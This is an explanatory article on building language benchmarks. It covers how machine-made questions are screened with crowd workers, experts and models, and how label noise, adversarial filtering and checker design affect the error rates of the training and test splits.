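# Checking Benchmark Questions with Crowd Workers, and Pairing Noisy Training Data with Clean Test Data

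## Benchmark questions, crowd workers and label noise

In language technology, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare systems. Writing good questions by hand is slow, so many builders have a program or a language model produce candidates in bulk. They then pay people on the internet to answer some of the candidates, and keep a question only if enough of them give the expected answer. Because every answer costs money, builders commonly check a small test set this way and do little or no checking of the much larger training set.

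An *item* is one question together with any answer options and its *key*, the answer that earns the point. The other options in a multiple-choice item are *distractors*, which the builder intends to be wrong. Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow*, give an example that a program assembled from the how-to website wikiHow. The task is to pick which of four goals the step "practice swings" serves. The key is "Play Golf", and one of the distractors is "Play Drums". Drummers also practice swings, with their sticks, so "Play Drums" is a reasonable answer, but it earns no point.

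An item is *faulty* if its key is wrong, it has more than one defensible answer, or nobody could answer it. "Practice swings" is faulty because it has two defensible answers. Its key is not wrong, so a proofreader who checked only the key would miss the fault.

### What the splits are for

Builders usually divide a dataset into splits. A model learns from the training split through a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers so that its answers match the answer key more often. Developers use the development split to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide how long to train. They use the test split only at the end, to estimate how well the model handles new questions. Beside the models' scores they often report a *human baseline*, the accuracy of people on the same items. In *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, a survey of benchmarks for reasoning about text,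 Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) note that training and development data are free to download while the test data often stay private, so that every system is tested on the same unseen questions.

The effect of a faulty item depends on whether it is in the test split or the training split. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items in a test split are faulty like "practice swings". If two models' scores differ by 2 percentage points, or 20 items, the faulty items alone could account for the gap. In a training split of several hundred thousand items, one bad item hardly matters, but thousands with the same flaw might matter a good deal.

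Training splits of that size are fairly recent. In the survey by Storks and colleagues, most benchmarks from 2005 to 2015 were small. Most later ones were much larger, some with more than 100,000 items, which made it possible to train the neural networks of the time on them. Few research groups can afford to have people write and proofread so many questions.

### Why machine-made items are cheap and unreliable

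A wikiHow article has a title, such as "How to Play Golf", and headings that name the steps. A program can remove "How to" from the title to get a goal and take any heading as a step, which gives a question and its key with little effort. Distractors are harder to find because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a distractor with little relation to the key makes the question trivial. If the key is "Play Golf", for example, "Clean Silver" is too easy to rule out. Their program therefore looked for goals that resemble the key. It turned phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar uses, and chose the nearest ones. "Play Drums", for instance, was close to "Play Golf".

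Such a search never tests whether the near neighbor is actually wrong. A distractor that closely resembles the key makes the question harder, but it is also more likely to be correct itself. Using less similar distractors avoids many of these errors but makes the questions easier.

Heilman and Smith (2010), in *Rating Computer-Generated Questions with Mechanical Turk*, used hand-written rules to turn Wikipedia sentences into reading-comprehension questions, producing hundreds per page. They paid online workers to rate 1,200 of the questions on a five-point scale, with five ratings for each. Only 12.9% had an average rating high enough to meet their threshold for an acceptable question. For example, the rules turned a sentence about a film whose production "came to an end" into "What did the production of Bezhin Meadow come to?", which averaged 2.0.

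Today's language models write far more fluently than those rules did, which helps with the Bezhin Meadow question. Fluency doesn't help with the "practice swings" question, where the wording is fine and the problem is how the options relate to one another. To find this fault, a reader has to check whether each distractor could be true.

### Three people answer one question

The usual way to get that reading is *blind answering*, in which a person answers the item without seeing the key and the builder then compares the answer with the key. Suppose three people answer "practice swings" blind. Two think of golf, and their answers match the key. The third plays in a band and chooses "Play Drums". That answer shows the builder which distractor caused the problem.

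A *k-of-n rule* keeps an item if at least k of n workers give the key. If only two of three workers give the key, a 2-of-3 rule keeps the item, but the 3-of-3 rule that Zhang and colleagues used removes it.

If the builder had shown the three people the key and asked whether it was correct, all of them could truthfully have said yes, since golf is a correct answer. When they answer without seeing the key, the drummer may come up with the other correct answer.

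The check can still miss the faulty item. If 7 in 10 people think of golf first, three independent workers will all choose golf with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the item will pass even the strict rule about a third of the time. If 9 in 10 think of golf first, it will pass about 73% of the time. These proportions are invented for illustration. The share of kept items that are faulty is the *residual error rate*.

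The check can also reject a sound item because a worker misreads it or clicks the wrong button. When workers split two to one, the builder may be unable to tell a careless worker from a thoughtful drummer. *Coverage* is the share of sound candidate items that survive the check, along with the range of content and difficulty they represent.

### Where the workers come from

Builders mostly find their checkers on crowdsourcing platforms, online marketplaces for small paid jobs. For two decades the best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. It once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. A requester there posts a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which is a self-contained job such as naming the color of a car in a photo. The requester sets the reward and decides how many workers may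 complete each task. For "practice swings" the requester would ask for three, and three different workers would each submit an answer.

Several cheap answers from non-experts can together be as good as an expert's. *Creating Speech and Language Data with Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Callison-Burch and Dredze, 2010) describes a 2008 experiment in which Snow and colleagues collected 21,000 labels for just over $25 and found that the combined judgments of several non-experts correlated strongly with those of experts. Heilman and Smith found something similar on a sample of 40 questions. The workers' average ratings correlated at 0.79 with Heilman's and at 0.74 with an independent computational linguist's, while the two specialists' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.65.

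Requesters can also restrict a task to workers with a minimum approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters approved rather than rejected. They can also require a *qualification*, an attribute of the worker's account such as location or a good record on earlier tasks. Mechanical Turk's own top qualification was called Masters. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* explain that statistical models awarded it based on approval rates, time on the marketplace and variety of work, and that workers could not apply for it. Zhang and colleagues required it together with an approval rate above 90%. An approval rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because requesters seldom know the right answers in advance and the platform automatically approved work if the requester did nothing.

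Prolific, a platform for academic researchers and AI developers, works in much the same way. The researcher estimates how long a job takes, sets the pay and states who is eligible, and eligible participants then see the job on their page. Prolific requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends $12 or more. It removes participants who collect too many rejections, so it asks researchers to reject work sparingly.

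Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), so a builder following one of the many published methods that rely on it will need another supplier. Prolific, one alternative, reported that as of April 2026 more than 245,000 participants had been active in the preceding 90 days (Osbourne, *What's New*, 2026).

Researchers disagree about how many respondents on such platforms are software. For the 2026 preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Prolific's research team recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Its tests flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. Another 2026 preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, reported that between 6% and 41% of participants, depending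 on the platform, failed tests that only 2.4% of people failed in person. The two teams used different tests, and Prolific has a commercial interest in the results, but both sets of figures show that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

### Random and systematic label noise

A label marks an answer in a dataset as right or wrong, and *label noise* is the portion of labels that are mistaken. How much harm this noise does depends heavily on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

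*Random label noise* does not consistently favor any option. Heilman and Smith had to reject the work of some people who were plainly clicking at random. Suppose 100 people answer the "practice swings" question and 20 of them click without reading. With four options, those 20 will add about five votes to each, which leaves the order unchanged. The more people answer, the more evenly the stray votes tend to spread. If a builder used such answers as training labels, the errors would pull the model in no consistent direction and would tend to average out over many items.

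The other 80 people read the question. If 56 of them choose golf and 24 choose drums, adding the random clicks gives 61 votes for "Play Golf", 29 for "Play Drums" and 5 for each remaining goal. Asking another thousand people will not shrink the surplus of votes for drums, because drums is a real second answer. Here the dataset is mistaken in recording "Play Drums" as wrong.

That record is an example of *systematic label noise*, which means wrong labels that follow a pattern a model can learn. The program counts a goal as wrong because the step came from a different article, and it looks for distractors among goals that resemble the key. Its mistakes will therefore tend to occur where two similar activities share a step. A model trained on enough of these items could learn to rule out the second activity. Making another 100,000 items with the same program would add similar mistakes in roughly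 the same proportion.

Whether workers' errors form a pattern or random noise can depend on small choices in the set-up. A lazy worker who always clicks the top option produces a pattern if the options appear in the same order for everyone. If the builder shuffles the order for each worker, the same habit produces random noise.

### Two decisions

Zhang and colleagues allowed their workers about 20 seconds per item. At Prolific's recommended minimum of $12 an hour, 20 seconds costs just under 7 cents, so three answers to one item cost 20 cents before the platform's fee. At that rate, checking a test split of 1,000 candidates would cost $200, while checking a training split of 300,000 items, which the program made almost for free, would cost $60,000.

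Datasets therefore commonly pair a large *noisy training split*, which people have checked lightly or not at all, with a small *clean test split*, which people have checked. Some faulty items will still pass the check and end up in the clean split, as "practice swings" would if all three workers happened to think of golf.

Anyone who builds a dataset this way has to decide which items to keep and how to divide the checking effort. A stricter rule for keeping items lets fewer faulty ones through but discards more sound ones. The effort can go toward checking more items or collecting more answers for each, and it can go entirely to the test split or be shared with the training data.

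## Producing candidate questions and screening them by machine

An item consists of a question, a correct answer (the key) and, for multiple choice, wrong answers (distractors). A program can copy some of these from text that a person wrote, but it has to generate the rest, and the faults tend to be in the parts it generates.

### Blanks, similar distractors and templates

The simplest method is to take a sentence from existing text and blank out a word, which becomes the key. A program might turn "The ferry was late because of the fog" into "The ferry was late because of the ___". If the original sentence was true, "fog" is a correct answer, but "storm" and "strike" fit just as well. Showing the reader the rest of the article may make clear which answer is right, but if the article never mentions the cause of the delay, the item stays unanswerable. Blanked-out text therefore tends to produce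 items that have a second correct answer or are unanswerable, but seldom items with a wrong key. These faults can be very common. In ReCoRD, a 2018 dataset of news text with blanks, workers gave the key on only half of the items that had passed a machine filter.

Choosing distractors by similarity, as the wikiHow program did for "practice swings", also leaves the marked answer correct. The usual problems are that a distractor is also correct or that the question is too easy.

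A template is a sentence with slots that a program fills from a database. Suppose the template is "Which river flows through [city]?" and the database lists only one river per city. If it lists the Rhône for Lyon, the answer "the Saône" is marked wrong, although both rivers run through Lyon. With the template "How many rivers flow through [city]?", the same gap makes the answer key 1 instead of 2. Either error will recur for every city with two rivers, which makes it systematic label noise in a training split. COVR, a set of questions about images, and QAMPARI, a set of questions with many answers, both started from questions that a program composed in roughly this way.

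### Whole questions from a language model

A language model can write the question, the key and the distractors together, but any of them can be faulty, so builders usually give the model something reliable to work from. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a Wikipedia article and had it write questions whose answers the article supported. The models under test had to answer without the article. For mathematics, GPT-4 wrote each question along with a short program, and the program's output became the key. One run cost about $15 in model fees.

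Checkers found errors in about 5% of the answers. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. Doctoral students checked the mathematics answers, and Mechanical Turk workers checked the rest. The workers saw the question, its answer and a paragraph from the source article, and judged whether the answer was correct. If the paragraph wasn't enough to decide, a second round of workers got the whole article.

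This check was not done blind, so it could easily miss a second correct answer. One of the economics items asks "What was a byproduct of Ford substantially increasing his workers' wages?" The keyed answer is that the raise gave them the means to become customers. Someone answering without seeing the key might well reply that fewer workers quit, which is also true. The 5% is probably close to the rate of wrong keys, but the share of faulty items is likely higher.

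GPT-4 also wrote harder questions when it was given an article. On economics questions written without an article, at least one model got every answer right and the median model scored 95%. On those written with articles, the best model missed 32%. The checkers found errors in about 3% of the economics items, so wrong answer keys could explain at most about a tenth of those misses. But when Li and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to write questions on the same economics topics, the best model missed only 13%. GPT-4 may have picked more obscure details than the workers did, or its questions may have had more faults that the checkers missed.

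Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared model-written questions with human-written ones more directly. They used two reading datasets that crowd workers had written with some care. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and CondaQA questions require working out what a negated statement implies. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2024, wrote new questions of both kinds for passages from these datasets.

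The instructions written for crowd workers made poor prompts. At best, a quarter of the first CondaQA questions were valid, meaning that they followed the dataset's guidelines. The team then had the model write eight questions for each passage and used more model calls to remove any that broke a rule. With enough rules, all 16 DROP questions in a trial batch were valid, but in a larger sample only 88.7% were. The figure for CondaQA was 72.8%. Such drops are unsurprising, because a method that produces 11% invalid questions will still yield a perfect batch of 16 about 15% of the time.

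A valid question can still be ambiguous, and these questions had no reliable answer key. Gill and colleagues therefore paid three Prolific workers to answer each question and kept it if at least two agreed. They collected 1,242 answers for $1,744, or about $1.40 each. Each answer cost about 20 times as much as one for a wikiHow item because the worker had to read a passage first.

Sixteen language-technology researchers rated the model's questions valid more often than human-written ones, without being told which were which. The rates were 64.5% and 58.1% for CondaQA, and 81.2% and 78.1% for DROP. But many of the model's questions were easy. For one passage about a football game, the human question was "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?", which requires the reader to find both touchdowns and subtract. The model asked how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which the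 reader can answer from one phrase because the passage describes his last one as "his second of the game".

All five models scored higher on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones in both datasets, although for Llama 3.3 on CondaQA the difference was only 0.4 points. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 72.4% on the human-written CondaQA questions and 83.1% on the model-written ones. On DROP, where the score measures word overlap with the answer key, its scores were 74.3 and 90.9. The ranking also changed, with GPT-4o last of the five on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the model-written ones.

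The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Each model-written set had only about 60 questions. The human-written DROP sample was also unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from DROP as a whole, close to its 84.8 on the model-written set. DROP's human writers also had to write questions that a reading model from 2017 could not answer. GPT-4 Turbo did not have to do this, which may explain part of the gap between the human-written and model-written questions.

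### HellaSwag

*Adversarial filtering* uses a model to remove whatever that model can solve easily. The best-known dataset built this way is HellaSwag, which was created because an earlier one, SWAG, had become too easy for models. Each SWAG item gives a video caption and four possible next sentences. The correct answer is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. When SWAG appeared in 2018, people scored 88% and the best systems scored under 60%. Soon afterward BERT, a language model from Google, scored above 86%.

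In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason by hiding the first caption. BERT still found the real ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. The wording of the machine-written endings differed so much from that of human ones that a model that had learned the difference could easily answer most items.

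For the new dataset the team took contexts and real endings from two sources, video captions in a collection called ActivityNet and passages from wikiHow. GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, wrote a large surplus of alternative endings. The filter then worked in a loop:

1. Split the items at random into 80% and 20%.
2. Train BERT on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the smaller part, replace the machine-written endings that BERT easily recognizes with others from the surplus.
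4. Start again with a new random split, and stop when BERT's accuracy no longer falls.

The loop works only if the surplus contains good endings. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's older generator, however often the loop ran, but it fell to roughly chance on endings from GPT. On wikiHow, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% for endings of one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three, because the generator is more likely to make a detectable mistake in a longer text. The team chose two-sentence endings for wikiHow.

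BERT could not check whether a machine-written ending that it misclassified as human was also a sensible continuation, so the team tested people on the filtered items, taking the majority vote of five workers. The workers chose the real ending for 93.5% of wikiHow items but only 60% of ActivityNet items. ActivityNet endings were about a third as long as wikiHow's, and many of the ones BERT misclassified were evidently plausible to people too, which gave those questions more than one correct answer.

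Several rounds of human work removed most of them. A worker saw the context with six endings, one real and five machine-written, and chose the most likely one. The team then kept the three machine-written endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two before the next worker saw the item. It gave more weight to workers with a better record of choosing real endings, and barred those who tended to prefer machine-written ones. If an item had a second correct answer, this procedure replaced that ending and kept the rest, where a k-of-n rule would have discarded the whole item. Finally, the team kept the 25,000 ActivityNet items and 45,000 wikiHow items on which workers were most likely to pick the real ending, which also removed contexts whose real ending people found odd.

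On the finished dataset, the majority vote of five workers was right 95.6% of the time. The best model that Zellers and colleagues tested, a large version of BERT, scored 47.3%. BERT's accuracy had risen during the human rounds, so workers had removed some endings that were hard for BERT.

Later models far exceeded that score, and researchers have recently examined what the items measure. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 items in the validation split, which most people use for testing because the real test split is private. The model labelled 8.0% of items as having more than one correct option and 1.1% as having an answer key that was not the best option. Items with more than one correct option were more common in the ActivityNet part (11.7%) than in the wikiHow part (6.2%). The human rounds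 had reduced the difference between the two sources but had not removed it.

The larger problem was that many items were trivial. In 85.1% of items, Gemini flagged a distractor as making no sense in any context, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. When Chizhov and colleagues deleted the context, an average of 68% of model predictions stayed the same. One version of Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model from Alibaba, picked the answer marked correct on 92% of items with the context and 70% without it.

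The worker rounds probably contributed to this. Keeping the endings that people like least removes second correct answers, but it also favors nonsense. In 2019, BERT could not recognize much of that nonsense, but newer models could. An adversarial filter protects a dataset only against giveaways that the filtering model can detect.

These figures come from a model that saw the answer key while labeling. In most categories, the model agreed with human annotators on a subsample about as well as they agreed with each other. The total also depends on what counts as an error. For example, Edwin Chen reviewed 300 HellaSwag items in 2023 and judged that 36% had errors.

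### Why screening against a model concentrates faults

HellaSwag's filter replaced distractors. Many benchmark builders apply the same idea to whole items by running a model on every candidate and dropping those where its answer matches the key. This removes trivial items but raises the share of faulty ones among those that remain.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are faulty, and the model's answer matches the key on 75% of the sound items and 10% of the faulty ones. The second figure is low because a correct answer counts as a miss when the key is wrong. The filter drops the items where the model matches the key, which removes 675 sound items and 10 faulty ones. Of the 315 items left, 90 are faulty, or 29%, up from 10% before filtering.

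In general, let *f* be the share of candidates that are faulty, *s* the share of sound items on which the model gives the key, and *w* the same share for faulty items. After the filter, the faulty share is

*f*(1 − *w*) / [*f*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)].

A stronger model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the sound items and hardly any more of the faulty ones. With the same 1,000 candidates and *w* still at 10%:

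| Sound items on which the model gives the key | Sound items left | Faulty items left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 90 | 17% |
| 75% | 225 | 90 | 29% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 45 | 90 | 67% |

The filter concentrates wrong keys more than any other kind of fault. An item like "practice swings" has two good answers, so a model may give the key half the time. If all 100 faulty items were of that kind, 50 would remain after filtering. With a model that is right on 75% of sound items, they would make up 18% of the remaining items.

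Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried such filters on four existing datasets, with 18 different models as the filter. The filters kept a disproportionate share of the items on which human annotators had disagreed. On MNLI, where models choose one of three labels for a pair of sentences, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. Annotators can disagree about subtle but sound items as well as faulty ones, and this experiment could not separate the two.

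Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from 2025, accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Audits have since found many faults in it, though their counts differ. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wrong or unphysical answer key in 16 of 99 physics questions, while *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports errors in 86 of 202. The filter cannot explain all of these errors, because experts writing at the edge of their fields would make some mistakes anyway.

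*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, so difficulty is less likely to explain its faulty questions. The team wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five leading models failed at least once in four tries. It then wrote four variants of each, which gave 315 complete families of questions. Four people answered the original question in each family, and a 3-of-4 rule removed 64 families. A closer audit removed even more, 115 of the remaining 251 (46%), for ambiguity, wrong keys, grading trouble or variants that changed the task. Some of those faults were in variants that the four people never saw, so 46% is not the residual error rate of the 3-of-4 rule.

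Human checking therefore matters most after a filter of this kind, and a check that was good enough for the original candidates may not be good enough for those that remain. Suppose a k-of-n rule passes 95% of sound items and 30% of faulty ones. If it is applied to the original 1,000 candidates, 3.4% of the items it passes are faulty, compared with 11% if it is applied to the 315 left after the filter. A builder who estimates the error rate should also sample from those 315, because a sample of the original candidates would give an estimate of 10%, while the true rate among the filtered items is 29%.

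The filter does make checking cheaper. At 20 cents for three answers, checking the 315 items it kept costs $63, against $200 for all 1,000. Only 10 of the 685 items it dropped, or 1.5%, are faulty, so a builder can put them in the training split with little checking. The builder can also return some to the test split, after the same human check, so that it includes easy questions again.

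## Choosing the checkers and setting their task

After machine screening, a builder has to decide who will check the remaining items and what to ask them. Crowd workers, experts and language models differ in cost, accuracy and the kinds of faults they miss.

### Crowd workers, experts and models on the same items

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared all three on TRUE, a benchmark for factual consistency. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, such as a summary, and the label records whether the second is consistent with the first. The team sampled 160 items from each of four datasets, which cover summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases.

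Four models labeled all 640 items, each with four differently worded prompts. The team averaged the labels from the two best, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, into a single model label. Three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each of 400 items. Two of the researchers acted as experts and labeled 222 items where a model's label differed from the dataset's. They worked separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed the items they disagreed on.

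The table uses kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

| Checkers | Items | Pairs of answers that agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, before discussion | 222 | 75.7% | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | 222 | 93.2% | 0.85 |
| Three crowd workers | 400 | 60.5% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, four prompts | 640 | 85.3% | 0.71 |
| PaLM 2, four prompts | 640 | 87.7% | 0.75 |
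| Four different models | 640 | 77.5% | 0.52 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The experts were given the harder items, on which the workers' kappa was zero and GPT-4's was 0.57. The GPT-4 and PaLM 2 rows measure each model's agreement with itself, so a mistake that GPT-4 makes with every prompt counts as agreement.

The models were also more accurate than the workers. The combined model label had an F1 score of 0.83 against the corrected labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. The workers' majority vote did little better than chance. Even when all three workers judged a text consistent, both the original and corrected labels marked it inconsistent 37.9% of the time. Nahum and colleagues estimate that models cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human annotators.

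These workers had no special training, though, and most stopped after a few items. Those who labeled more were more accurate. Other crowds have done much better. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) recruited German speakers through Prolific to label TikTok material for hate speech. An expert then judged 120 of the same items without seeing the workers' labels, and agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous.

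*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) again favors models over crowds. Its three authors, all doctoral students, classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies using written rules, as did 13 models and 165 crowd workers. Apart from one older model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less. All three groups tended to disagree on the same texts, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unclear texts or rules.

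Crowd workers can also cost more than their advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers paid 41 crowd workers but had to disregard the answers of 23, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were right more often (80.8% against 68.5%), although the student sample was too small to rule out chance.

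### Items that crowd workers cannot judge

Few crowd workers could answer the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If three workers guess among four options, all three will choose the answer marked correct about 1.6% of the time, whether the item is sound or faulty. A builder who keeps only the items on which all three match the key then pays for uninformative answers and loses nearly all the sound items. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) left crowd workers out of its comparison because its datasets needed specialized knowledge that they might not have.

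Sometimes the builder can supply a text that contains the missing knowledge. In *Crowd-sourcing annotation of complex NLU tasks*, Lavee, Kotlerman and colleagues (2019) asked workers whether a speaker in a debate had made a given claim. They first showed workers single sentences that resembled the claim. When workers saw the whole speech, they found 28% of the claims that had not been found in any of those sentences. Speakers often implied a claim over several sentences, and sometimes the relevant sentence was not among those shown.

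Longer texts cost more to check, and workers are more likely to skim them. Before paying for a full check, a builder can have experts label a few dozen items and test workers on them. If the workers score close to chance even with the source text in front of them, experts need to check the items.

### Models that check tests for models

Models tend to make the same mistakes. This makes it a problem to have a model do all the checking, even though it costs less, because the finished items will be used to score other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap in mistakes is larger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

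Adding more models to the panel helps less than one might expect. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine models was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

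Suppose a model answers 1,000 valid items blind and the builder drops the 100 it gets wrong. A second model also fails 100 of the 1,000, including 60 of the dropped items, so its score rises from 90% on the full set to 96% on the 900 items kept. A third model that also scores 90% on the full set, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, would still score about 90%. The check therefore makes the second model look better than an equally good one. A wrong key can also survive the check if it matches a mistake that models share, and models then earn points for making that mistake.

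Models are particularly weak at recognizing a second correct answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), models agreed with human graders on riddle answers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But individual models rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct. "Play Drums" is a valid answer that differs from the expected one, and a high overall kappa would not reveal that models often reject such answers.

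The TRUE experiment had a similar circularity. Labels could change only where the combined model label disagreed with the original, and because the labels were yes or no, every change was toward the models' answer. When Nahum and colleagues scored nine models on the corrected labels, GPT-4 moved from third place to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third. The experts had worked blind, so the corrections are probably right. But any errors the models shared with the original labels remained, because nobody had looked for them.

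It is safer to use models to choose which items people should check most carefully. In *CulturalRiddles*, when two model judges disagreed about an answer, human graders also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate for other answers. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending such cases to people. The builder should also have people check a random sample of the items on which the models agree, because any errors the models share would be among those items.

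### Blind answering and confirmation

A human checker can either answer the item blind or see the key and judge whether it is right. The second method, confirmation, is usually faster because verifying an answer takes less work than finding one.

But asking workers to approve the key can miss a second correct answer, as with "practice swings", and it encourages workers to agree. Most keys are right, so a worker who approves everything will usually be correct and will finish quickly. In blind answering, the worker has to choose between the options, and guessing among four matches the key only a quarter of the time.

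Some items are nevertheless impractical to answer blind. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) uses Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata to build questions such as "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" Its questions have 13 answers on average, and finding them all could mean reading many articles. The team instead showed workers a question, one answer and links to the relevant articles, and asked whether the text supported that answer. This can catch wrong answers but not missing ones, so the team had to look for those separately, on a subset of the questions.

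COVR (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) asks questions about sets of up to five photographs, such as "How many people are erasing a mark from a paper?" It showed workers the answers to confirm, rather than having them answer blind. The instructions said that most examples were correct but that it was important to catch the wrong ones. People later answered 160 of the approved questions, which workers had reworded, and were right 91.9% of the time. The remaining 8% would include people's own mistakes, faults introduced by the rewording and any faulty items that the confirmation had missed.

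The builder can also combine the two methods by having a worker answer first, then see the key and judge whether it is also acceptable. Or the builder can ask the worker to mark every option that could be right. For "practice swings", that would make even a golfer consider the drums, though each item would take a few more seconds.

### An option for questions without one right answer

Whichever method the builder uses, workers need a way to report a faulty question. Without one, a worker who sees two good answers, or none, has to guess, and some faulty questions will pass the vote by chance and look the same as sound ones. If two answers are equally good, a majority of three guessing workers will choose the keyed answer half the time. If there are four options and no way to tell which is right, a majority will choose it about 16% of the time.

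COVR's workers could mark an answer right or wrong, or choose "I cannot understand the question" or "I cannot determine if the answer is correct". The last option was for cases such as a question about "the man wearing a hat" when the photographs show two such men. Because the options are separate, the builder can tell whether to reword the question or replace a photograph.

Lavee and colleagues first asked workers to answer yes or no to whether a speaker had made a claim, and found that many answered no if the speaker had only implied it. They changed the choices to "explicit", "implicit" and "no mention", and added examples of implied claims to the instructions.

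Workers who can mark items as unanswerable may do so just to skip hard ones. The builder can watch for this by including sound items with known answers and checking which workers mark them as unanswerable.

### From the pilot to the pay

A pilot, in which a few people check a small batch, shows whether workers understand the task. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students labelled the opinions in German restaurant reviews. They were supposed to leave a category such as price blank if the sentence did not mention it. Despite written guidelines and a video, two of them marked every unmentioned category as "neutral". This mistake would recur in sentence after sentence, creating systematic label noise, and a pilot of 20 sentences would probably have exposed it. Disagreement in a pilot may also mean that the instructions are vague.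 When Nakamura and colleagues clarified an underspecified set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

The next step is a qualification test. For COVR, Bogin and colleagues labeled 100 items themselves and found 83% of them valid. They tested workers on items like these, gave feedback to those who scored above 85%, and admitted them to the main task. That threshold is lower than it sounds, because on the full 100 items a worker who approved everything would score 83%, and one who rejected just 3 of the 17 faulty items and approved the rest would pass with 86%. A better test would score valid and faulty items separately and set a minimum for each.

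The COVR team continued to sample the workers' answers and measured their accuracy at 95% to 98%. The team had found 17% of the items in its own sample invalid, so a worker who was 95% accurate could still miss 5 of every 17 faulty items. The workers also rejected 17% of the items in the main task. This match is reassuring about the total, but it doesn't show that they rejected the right items.

Planted errors keep testing workers after they qualify. QAMPARI inserted wrong answers in 10% of cases and rejected workers who failed to spot them. It also reviewed every answer that workers marked incorrect and 5% of those they marked correct. 24 people checked 30,259 answers and validated 96.6% of them. On average, each person checked about 1,260 answers, enough to include more than a hundred planted errors.

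Planted errors also let a builder estimate how many errors the workers missed. Suppose, for illustration, that workers catch 80% of the planted errors. If the 3.4% of real answers they reject are all wrong, then about 3.4 / 0.8 = 4.25% of the real answers were wrong, and roughly 0.9% of the answers kept would still be wrong. The true figure would probably be higher, because planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones.

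The method fails if workers recognize the planted items. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), where workers labeled images, planted images made up 10% of assignments but only about 2% of the distinct images, so each appeared more than five times as often as an ordinary image. Lavee and colleagues used a platform that showed workers the correct answer after each test question and removed anyone who scored below 75% on these questions. Agreement among the remaining workers was still poor, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.40 for experts. The team suspected that some workers had learned to recognize the test questions, or were sharing the answers, and were careful only on those.

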